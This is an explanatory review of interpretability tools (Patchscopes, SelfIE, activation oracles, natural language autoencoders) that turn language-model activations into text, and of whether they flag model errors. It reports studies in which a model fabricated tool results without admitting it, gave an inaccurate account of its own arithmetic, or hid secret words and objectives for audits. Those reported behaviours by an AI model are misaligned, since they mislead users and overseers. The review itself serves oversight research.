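# Whether natural-language explanations of neural network activations track a model's errors and confabulation

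## Activations, explanations and two kinds of false statement

Natural-language explanations of activations are short texts in which one AI system describes the internal state of another. The system described is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and its internal state consists of numbers. Several research groups have built tools that turn those numbers into English sentences, so that people can read what a model has computed but not put into its answer. One hope is that when a chatbot gives a wrong date or makes up a court case, a description of its internal state at that moment might show some trace of the problem, even if the answer sounds confident. It is still an open question whether these descriptions change when the model goes wrong, and whether they correctly describe what the internal state does. Both questions are hard to settle because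 the describing system is usually a language model too, and it also makes things up.

### What an activation is

A language model takes in text and computes which token is likely to come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and special characters. The model outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each pass runs through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a block of simple units called neurons processes the information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

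Every token position has its own list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and an activation is the list at one token position after one layer. For example, the standard setup in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses the activation after layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model with 36 layers. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and a text of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 activations, one per token per layer.

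The entries have no labels. Their roles emerged as training adjusted the model to predict text better, without anyone choosing them. A typical neuron responds in many unrelated contexts, so looking for a single neuron that stands for Texas does not work. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

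Lindsey and colleagues got around this by training a substitute for part of the model. The substitute had 30 million artificial units called features, many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. The researchers then traced how the features influenced one another. This gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, reports in its summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that understanding the result took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words. A tool that produced readable sentences directly from the activation would save most of that labor.

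### Asking the model, or reading its activations

Asking a model how it reached an answer is the easiest way to find out, but Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case where this fails. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the sum 36+59 and traced the features behind its answer. Two paths ran in parallel. One combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

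Then they asked the model how it got the answer. It described the schoolbook method: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". When they traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same rough and last-digit features as before.

The researchers did the tracing in a substitute model, which could have misled them. But the last-digit feature also affected the original model's output. It was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

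Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to calculate by whatever internal method gave correct predictions. Nothing forced the two to agree. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the case as omission because the model's account leaves out the shortcuts. That label seems too mild, since the reply also reports a carrying step that the tracing did not find.

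A self-report can also be correct without the model accessing its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to do so in training. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether experiments in which models had predicted labels computed from their own internal states required such access. Simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well as the models, so success at the task did not require access to the internal state. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that altering a model's internal state changed its reports about that state, even though the model had no earlier output from which to infer the change. Some self-reports therefore depend on the state they describe, but this result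 does not establish that an ordinary answer to "how did you get that?" does.

An explainer takes an activation from the target model (the model under study) and produces text about it, without asking the target model anything. The main types are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in words that a second network can use to rebuild it. An explainer therefore doesn't rely on the target model's learned accounts of itself, but it can still produce plausible stories learned in its own training.

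### Errors, fabrications and false explanations

When something false turns up, in an answer or in an explanation of it, there are three situations to keep apart.

A model that picked up a wrong date from its training text may produce it exactly as it would a correct one, with no internal sign of the error. The internal signal can even be misleading. Anthropic describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names that switch the circuit off. When the model recognizes a name but has no other facts about the person, these features may still fire, and the model then makes up an answer while its internal state indicates a known subject.

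In one kind of false statement, the model internally represents what it writes as invented. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that it could not complete because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the runs in which the model wrote a fake result and did not admit it. NLA explanations of activations from the fake passages included phrases like "mock license records", which the researchers treat as a sign that the model represented the material as untrue. This is suggestive but a little circular, because the evidence comes from an explainer, and the reliability of explainers is itself in doubt.

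The explainer can make a false claim even when the target model has done nothing wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, was only reading a sentence stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, and a few words later as Tracy Ellzell.

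Lek and colleagues count a claim as confabulated if the source text contradicts it or fails to support it. This definition can include true claims. If an explanation mentions a rhyme the model is planning but has not yet written, the text so far does not support the claim, but the claim may still be true of the activation. Claims about the text are easy to check, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. So when an explanation contains the words "invented figures", it may be correctly reporting a fabrication, or it may be making a false claim about an honest answer.

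The literature uses "confabulation" for fabrications by both the target model and the explainer. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set of scientific errors, applies the word to fluent model output with subtle factual mistakes, while Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, apply it to false statements in the explanations. The term comes from neurology. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Korsakoff described confabulation in amnesic patients. Psychologists later saw something similar in healthy people when shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings favored the pair on the right, then cited its color or softness as the reason. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their own behavior using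 plausible theories about causes rather than introspection, and that their explanations are correct when the theory happens to fit.

The human sense of "confabulation" fits one of the AI cases badly. As Bortolotti (2017) points out in *Stranger than Fiction*, a person who confabulates believes the story, while someone who knows it is untrue is lying. A model that internally represents its fake license records as fake is closer to lying. It is clearer to call the target model's inventions "fabrications" and to keep "explainer confabulation" for false or unsupported claims in explanations.

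### Tracking and causal faithfulness

An explanation *tracks* errors if it differs reliably between cases where the target model is wrong and matched cases where it is right. The cases need to be matched because, if most of the wrong answers concern obscure people and most of the right ones concern celebrities, an explainer that merely mentions obscurity will appear to detect errors.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) defines a separate property, *causal faithfulness*. An explanation is faithful when the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. The natural test is to change the state and observe the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active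 along the way. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An explanation that says the model reached "Austin" by way of Texas therefore passes the test.

An explanation can be faithful without tracking errors. If a model has wrongly learned that the capital of Texas is Houston, a perfectly faithful explanation would describe a step from Dallas to Texas, then one from Texas to Houston. Nothing in the explanation would mark the answer as wrong. A reader who knows the right capital would spot the mistake, but could have spotted it from the answer alone.

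Conversely, an explanation can help detect a model's errors even if it is false about the computation. Suppose an explainer produces "the model is hiding its doubts from the user" for most wrong answers and very few right ones, but the state it responds to is just a weak memory of the name in the question, and removing that state leaves the answer unchanged. Šekrst and Geld make the general point with the explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part can be enough to identify the state even if the second is wrong.

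### Measuring whether explanations track errors

In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 wrong and 900 right. An explainer's text suggests a problem with ("flags") 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones.

- The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that get a flag: 60 / 100 = 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that get a flag: 90 / 900 = 10%.
- The share of flags that are correct is 60 / (60 + 90) = 40%.

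These explanations do track errors, provided the right and wrong answers are otherwise comparable, since a wrong answer is six times as likely to be flagged. Yet most flags fall on right answers, because there are so many more of them. The share of flags that are correct falls further when errors are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and both rates stayed the same, there would be 6 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so only about 6% of flags would be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the explanations track errors. In the original example, the explainer classifies 870 answers correctly (60 flagged wrong ones and 810 unflagged right ones), while an explainer that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly.

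A judge, often another language model, can score how strongly each explanation suggests an error instead of giving a yes-or-no flag. The usual summary of these scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the score needed for a flag falls. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

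The invented flags can be treated as a crude score, with 1 for a flagged answer and 0 for an unflagged one. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. In 60 × 810 = 48,600 pairs, only the wrong answer has a flag. In another 37,800 pairs, both answers have a flag or neither does, and these count half. The AUROC is (48,600 + 18,900) / 90,000 = 0.75. It would still be 0.75 with only 10 wrong answers in 1,000 if the flag rates stayed the same, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC even when nearly all its flags are false alarms.

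### What tracking requires

Explanations can track errors only if the activation contains some sign of the error and the explainer both reads that sign and reports it reliably. Each of these conditions can fail separately. Bazzani and Mossing suggest similar reasons why useful information is missing from NLA explanations: the activation may not contain it, training may not reward reporting it, or the explainer may not yet have learned to report it.

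Two of their results illustrate the difference. They tested models trained to keep a secret word, and for six of these words the NLA revealed the secret more often from an early-layer activation than from the layer-24 activations it was trained on. A sign can therefore exist in the model but be weak or absent in the activation someone chose to explain. They also tested whether explanations of old book excerpts revealed the historical period. Performance on this test rose early in training and then declined, although the NLA kept getting better at rebuilding activations. The activations had not changed, so the later explanations left out information that earlier ones had conveyed.

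Suppose, in the invented example, that 80 of the 100 wrong answers leave a sign in the activation, and that the explainer detects 70 of these signs and mentions 60. A perfect explainer could then raise the hit rate from 60% to at most 80%. In some of the 90 false alarms, the model may have been unsure but right, so the flag was correct about its state. In others, the explainer may have described doubt that wasn't there. Counting flags can't distinguish these cases. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read one chosen property from activations, can at least test whether the sign is there, because it doesn't have to put anything into words.

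## How activations are turned into text

A probe can only predict what someone trained it to predict. To get sentences out of an activation, researchers can use another language model. An activation is as long as the list of numbers that represents a token in the prompt, so researchers can replace one token's numbers with the activation and let the model continue writing. Most explainers use some form of this insertion, but they differ in the instructions in the rest of the prompt and in how much training the writing model gets beforehand.

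### Inserting activations into an untrained model

The logit lens, an older tool, produces only single tokens from an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as treating a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and listing the tokens that would then be most likely.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, got whole phrases out of models they had not trained for the purpose. Their method has four steps:

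1. Run the target model on a source text and save the activation at one token and one layer.
2. Transform the activation if necessary, for example with a learned linear map when a different model will read it.
3. Run a second prompt, which contains a placeholder such as "x", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's numbers with the saved activation and let the model finish the computation and write.

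The second prompt determines what kind of answer the model gives. The researchers got descriptions by using a prompt that listed a few names, each followed by a description, and ended with the placeholder. They tried this on the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. With the activation from layer 1 or 2, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". With layer 4, it described a title held by queens. It did not name Diana until layer 6, when it also gave her dates and mentioned her marriage to Prince Charles. The model seems to assemble the name over its first six layers, starting from the last word.

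The model no longer has the source text when it writes the description, so the activation is its only source for the fact that the text was about Diana. But the model may already have had her dates in memory and added them after identifying her name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the insertion can add information, so a correct description doesn't prove that the activation contained everything in it. The same applies to every later explainer.

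The method beat a probe on six of 12 tasks and clearly lost on one. When the task was to name a company's CEO from the activation of the company's name, the method scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 tokens for at least one insertion layer, while the probe was scored on a single prediction and often had very few training examples.

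Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used much the same idea on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. They put the activation into five placeholders at layer 3 and started the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They noticed that the model tended to keep writing after it had used up what the activation provided. An activation for Mount Everest might produce "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", with everything after the name coming from the model's habit of finishing sentences. To separate the two, they scored each word by how much the activation raised its probability:

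relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

In an invented example, "Everest" might have a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.89. "Attraction" might have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, for a score of 0.05. By this measure, the activation is largely responsible for "Everest" but has little effect on "Attraction".

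Chen and colleagues also tested the method on text-based games, asking for the state of an object, such as whether a door was open. The descriptions recovered 60% to 80% of this information, about as much as a probe trained on 100 examples.

### Training a model to answer questions

A language model that hasn't been trained to explain activations has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of an input word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an unmodified copy of the target model as an explainer, it produced nonsense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents training as the remedy but questions how well this training generalizes to new kinds of activation.

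Training requires activations paired with correct descriptions, and no such dataset existed. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built one for *LatentQA*. They put an instruction, such as telling the assistant to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary piece of dialogue and saved the target model's activations as it processed the dialogue. They then had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They gave the activations and a question to a decoder, which was a copy of the target model, and trained it to produce the matching answer. They could use activations from the dialogue alone, in which case the decoder had to rely on whatever information about the instruction those activations contained.

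Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, turned this into a general-purpose tool. A prompt to their oracle gives the layer number, then one placeholder per activation (they use question marks), then any question in plain English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation v to the numbers h already at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

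The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula stretches or shrinks v to the length of h before adding it. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 200), the oracle adds (0, 5) and continues with (3, 9). This lets the oracle take activations from different layers, whose typical lengths differ a lot. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's numbers instead of adding to them. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at their chosen layer, the activations grew 100,000-fold in length during training.

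Their training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 come from the question-and-answer data of Pan and colleagues.
- 336,000 are yes/no questions made from seven existing datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true.
- 600,000 are context prediction. The oracle gets one or more activations and has to write the tokens that came just before or just after them, up to a few dozen. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the answer.

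The true-or-false questions train the oracle on a task close to error detection, but the statements come from a dataset, and the training includes no examples of the target model's own mistakes labeled as mistakes. Context prediction trains the oracle to infer the surrounding text from an activation, so it may answer questions from that inferred text without using anything else in the activation.

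Training oracles on more varied data generally helped. In a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, the full training mixture did best in ten of 12 combinations of model and test. On Qwen3-8B, with the total held at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included context prediction beat one without it on most tests, so size alone does not explain the gain. The full mixture of a million examples did better still. In one test, the researchers trained target models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then took activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as a favorite food. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the extra kinds of data made no clear difference for that model.

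Later training recipes change both the data and the input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticizes the original conversational data and the use of context prediction as a training task. It recommends better conversations, text written by the target model, stronger injection, and activations from several layers and positions at once. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that receives activations from every layer of the target, each inserted at the matching layer of the oracle. Questions about the user and context prediction on web text each make up 37.5% of its training data. In the remaining quarter, the oracle predicts what the target will write next, either in a reply or in its step-by-step reasoning. This last task seems closest to what an error detector needs, because it concerns the target's own output.

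### The two halves of a natural language autoencoder

An oracle can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. Its user also has to know what to ask, and the question may suggest an answer. An NLA avoids both problems by testing whether a second model can rebuild an activation from its description alone, instead of comparing the description with a known answer. The second model should be able to do this if the description captures the activation.

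In the version Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, both halves start as copies of the target model, and the verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt tells it to act as a careful AI researcher and asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, with a placeholder where the vector belongs. The researchers rescale the activation to a fixed length, usually much longer than the vector for an ordinary word, and substitute it for the placeholder before the first layer. They suspect, but have not studied closely, that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change and reaches the layers that can use it.

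The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after the layer the activation came from, so a reconstructor for layer 24 keeps only the first 24 layers. It receives the description inside a short fixed prompt and never sees the original text. The researchers take its activation at the last token of that prompt and apply a learned affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is there because a model that has just read a description of a text is in a different state from one that has just read the text itself.

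Training tries to make the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations as small as possible:

L = E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, AV the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor, and E an average over many activations and the descriptions sampled for them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

A raw distance is hard to interpret, because activations that all resemble one another are easy to approximate. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) therefore compares the loss with that of a lazy strategy, which is to guess the average activation h̄ every time:

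FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

An NLA's FVE is 1 if it reconstructs activations perfectly, 0 if it does only as well as always guessing the average activation, and below 0 if it does worse.

### The warm start on Claude's guesses

Training is unstable if the verbalizer and reconstructor both start as plain copies, because the verbalizer writes nonsense and the reconstructor has nothing to learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5.

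The researchers give Claude a piece of text cut off at a random point, without any activations, and ask for the four or five most important features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They tell Claude to concentrate on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text stops. For a history article that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the dynasty's name needed completing and that the text was in the style of a formal chronicle. The researchers then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's description from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description. This training alone usually brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4.

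An NLA first learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt for these guesses "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Some features of Claude's text, such as short paragraphs with topic headings, are still visible at the end of training.

The prompt encourages Claude to use words like "often" and "typically" where the model would be uncertain, so a hedge in a finished explanation may reflect this style rather than show that the activation encodes uncertainty. The prompt also suggests ten types of feature to look for, from grammar to genre. None of them is whether the text is true, and the closest is hedging in the text's own wording. An NLA can still learn to mention falsehood if this helps the reconstructor, but the warm start does little to train it to do so.

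### Why one half needs reinforcement learning

After the warm start, the verbalizer and reconstructor train together without any more descriptions from Claude. At each step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, the reconstructor rebuilds them from the descriptions, and training updates both based on the reconstruction errors.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. It outputs a list of numbers, and a small change in any of its weights changes those numbers slightly. Calculus therefore gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

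The verbalizer outputs words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. If "college" would have led to a better reconstruction than "university", the reconstruction error can't be used directly to work out how to change the weights that produced "university". Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by comparing several attempts. Bazzani and Mossing sample eight descriptions of each activation. Suppose their average squared error is 0.30 and one of them gets 0.20. Training then makes that description more likely and the worse-than-average ones less likely. The score applies to the whole description, so a false detail in an otherwise useful description becomes more likely too.

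The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes two adjustments that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make to the verbalizer's reward. One is to use the negative logarithm of the squared error, so that halving the error raises the reward by the same amount whether the error was large or small. The researchers introduced the logarithm to handle a few extreme activations in one model. They no longer need it for that, and informal tests suggest that the verbalizer writes better without it.

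The other adjustment is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It lowers the reward as the verbalizer's word choices drift away from those of a reference model. Bazzani and Mossing use the verbalizer from the start of the run as the reference. Without some such restraint, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't read, because the loss depends only on how well the reconstructor can use the text. In early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE went up. With the warm start and the KL penalty, the text stays readable, although the writing still gets worse as training goes on.

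Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached final values between 0.6 and 0.8. *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, the description page of a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, lists 0.752. A score in this range leaves a fifth or more of the variation unexplained, and a high score doesn't guarantee that every sentence of a description is true.

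The text used to train NLAs may limit what their explanations can reveal about a model's mistakes. For the Claude NLAs, about 95% of this text resembled general pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. The released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer was trained half on web text and half on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. These NLAs therefore learned mostly from activations produced while the target model processed text it had not written. People who use an NLA to examine an answer the target model made up are applying it to activations produced while the model was writing its own text.

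### One activation through the whole loop

Bazzani and Mossing print a description from an example in which Qwen3-8B reads a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The excerpt ends with "would like to raise awareness of". The activation at "of" after layer 24 is a list of 4,096 numbers.

The verbalizer receives this list and writes three short paragraphs describing a university presentation promoting a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. In the last paragraph, it gives the final words as "the awareness of" and predicts that something like "Korean culture" or "Korean language learning" will follow. It gets the topic, setting and grammar right but names the wrong university.

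The reconstructor receives the three paragraphs and produces 4,096 numbers. The error for this description is the squared distance between those numbers and the original activation. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce that error. It also makes the verbalizer more or less likely to write similar descriptions, depending on how the error compares with those of other descriptions of the same activation.

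The FVE calculation is easier to follow with two invented activations of two entries each, all of length 1:

| | Original | Rebuilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |
| Second activation | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.13 + 0.27 = 0.40 |

The average error is 0.24. The average of the two originals is (0.6, 0), and the squared distance from each original to that average is 0.64. So FVE = 1 − 0.24 / 0.64 = 0.625, which is within the usual range for a finished NLA.

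This figure combines two very different scores, 1 − 0.08 / 0.64 = 0.875 for the first activation and 1 − 0.40 / 0.64 = 0.375 for the second. Published FVEs are averages over thousands of activations, so they give little idea of how well any one description did. Someone investigating a single suspicious answer would want the error for the activations in that answer.

### A parallel invention

Several people have proposed checking a description by rebuilding the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt for a similar design called a Consistency Lens. They also credit Chalnev with independently developing nearly the same method, published as *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The term "cycle-consistent" comes from machine translation, where translating a sentence into another language and back should return roughly the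 original.

Chalnev's decoder corresponds to the verbalizer, and the encoder corresponds to the reconstructor. Both are lightly modified copies of Qwen3-8B. The decoder's descriptions can be at most 128 tokens long, and training again combines reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The main difference is the warm-up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude's guesses, while Chalnev used about 50,000 examples of the kind oracles train on, which involve answering questions about instructions and predicting nearby tokens. The decoder's descriptions are mostly guesses at the surrounding text. At the word "She" in a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, the decoder wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev suspects that the later training reinforces whatever kind of text the decoder starts out producing. If so, NLA explanations sound like accounts of a model's thinking partly because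 Claude wrote the warm-up examples that way.

Training data also limited what the decoder could convey. A decoder trained only on English was close to chance at conveying which language a text was in. A probe on the same activations was right more than 99% of the time, so the activations did contain that information. Adding multilingual text to its training data raised the decoder's accuracy to between 78.5% and 85.5%.

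Chalnev measured reconstruction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and reached about 0.8. This is not comparable to an FVE of 0.8. In the invented example above, the second activation and its reconstruction have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8, but the score for that activation was 0.375. The measures differ because activations tend to share a common direction. Getting that direction right is enough for a decent cosine similarity but does not raise the FVE.

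### Reading several layers and positions

A basic NLA takes as input the activation at one token position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it can miss what the model represents elsewhere. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published three ways of widening this input for Qwen3-8B.

Their multilayer NLA gives the verbalizer 28 activations from the same token, one from each layer from 8 to 35, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only the activation from layer 24. The researchers found no clear benefit from having it rebuild several layers. The multilayer NLA was better at revealing secret words that the basic one had found more easily in early layers, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. Because the reward depends only on layer 24, training does little to encourage the verbalizer to include information from other layers unless it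 helps rebuild that activation.

The second change adds a summary of everything earlier in the text. For each earlier position s, the system computes a weight from the similarity between that position's activation and the current one, then takes a weighted average:

z(t) = Σₛ aₛ · W_V h(s), where aₛ is proportional to exp(τ · cos(h(t), W_K h(s)))

The matrices W_K and W_V and the number τ are learned, and the weights aₛ sum to 1. The verbalizer receives z(t) as a 29th input. Adding this input improved results on the test in which explanations had to reveal a book's historical period, and made little difference elsewhere.

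A simpler design gives the verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens directly. It had similar benefits, but its longest verbatim quotations from the source text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the basic NLA. Copying the text becomes an easier way to help the reconstructor when the verbalizer has activations from more positions.

The third change is mean pooling, in which the NLA describes the average of the activations in a window of neighboring tokens. In a 16-token window, a signal present at every token keeps its full strength, but a signal at only one token shrinks to a sixteenth. Pooling made secret words harder to find because they showed up mainly at the token that opens the model's reply. To prepare an NLA for these averages, Bazzani and Mossing trained it on single tokens three-quarters of the time and otherwise on windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. They also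 gave some of their NLAs a short final phase of training against false claims.

Giving the verbalizer more input makes it more likely to receive a sign of an error, but also makes its explanation harder to trace to a source. A basic explanation describes one activation, which researchers can alter to see what happens. When the verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers and a summary of all the preceding text, a phrase in its explanation could come from any of these inputs.

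### Training and running costs

Patchscopes and SelfIE need no training. Oracles take little compute to train because they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights. Training an NLA requires a warm start for both halves, then reinforcement learning with two models and many sampled descriptions.

| Explainer | Target model | Training compute | Source |
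|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 hours on one H100 chip | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | 90 H200 chip-hours | Karvonen and colleagues |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | Gemma-3-27B | 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that training an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, which is closer in size to the Gemma model, took about 36 hours on one B200, a newer and faster chip. The Gemma run took 16 times as many chip-hours and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

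Running an NLA is the bigger obstacle in practice. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at one layer means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this roughly the practical limit, and they examine only selected parts of longer transcripts. If a sign of fabrication appears at only a few tokens, an investigator who samples 50 tokens from a long answer may miss it.

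There are some ways to reduce the amount of text. *NLA explanations can be shortened* reports that a small penalty on length during training shortens descriptions by about 40% with a fairly small reduction in FVE. Pooling tokens into windows of 16 reduces the number of descriptions for the 10,000-token conversation from 10,000 to 625. An oracle can answer a narrow question in a single word, but the investigator has to know which question to ask.

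The two designs can also be combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 and trained them further to answer questions. These did better than an oracle trained on the questions alone. In many cases, so did models first trained to write out the tokens preceding an activation, which takes much less compute. Longer NLA training before the questions did not reliably improve results. Much of the benefit may come from the model adapting to activations as input.

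### In what sense a model explains itself

The explainer in these methods starts from the target model's weights. In that sense, the common description of a model explaining its own activations is accurate. An oracle is the target model plus a LoRA adapter. During training, Karvonen and colleagues switch the adapter off to collect the target's activations, then on again to train the oracle. In an NLA, the verbalizer and reconstructor both start with the target's weights.

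After that they are separate systems, and the target's weights stay unchanged. The verbalizer receives only the activation, not the conversation. The page for the released Qwen verbalizer warns that training has entirely repurposed the model, so it no longer works as a general language model. An NLA's description of Claude is therefore closer to an interpretation by a separate model, which shares Claude's earlier training but was then trained for a different task, than to Claude's own account.

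Starting from a copy makes sense because the copy already uses the same internal representations. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could. The two models don't have to be identical, though. Ghandeharioun and colleagues got better descriptions of names by moving activations from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna into the 13-billion-parameter version, although this did not help with Pythia, another model family. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss of FVE.

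Auditors often receive a modified model, so they depend on verbalizers that still work after a model has changed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbalizer for each modified model would take more resources than the audit. The study applied existing verbalizers to 12 models that had since learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers were given no information about which word each model was hiding, so this is fairly good evidence that the word came from the activations.

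The evidence is weaker when the explainer starts from the model under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned a hidden objective partly from made-up research documents. The NLA's training text contained none of those documents, but the model it started from had already been trained on them. Some mentions of the fictional research in the explanations could therefore have come from the verbalizer's starting weights rather than from the activations.

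Shared memory is a particular problem for detecting errors. If a model has learned a wrong fact, a copy of it starts with the same error, so it can't detect the mistake from what it has already learned.

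## Whether activations show that a model is wrong

If a verbalizer shares the target model's false beliefs, any warning it gives has to come from the activation. Researchers can test whether activations contain signs of error without generating explanations, mostly by training probes but also by altering activations and observing the result. They usually call both ordinary errors and fabrications "hallucinations".

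### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for correctness, researchers ask a model questions, mark its answers right or wrong, and save the activation at a chosen layer and token of each answer. They then fit a classifier that predicts the mark from the activation. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use a linear probe, the simplest kind:

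p = σ(w · h + b)

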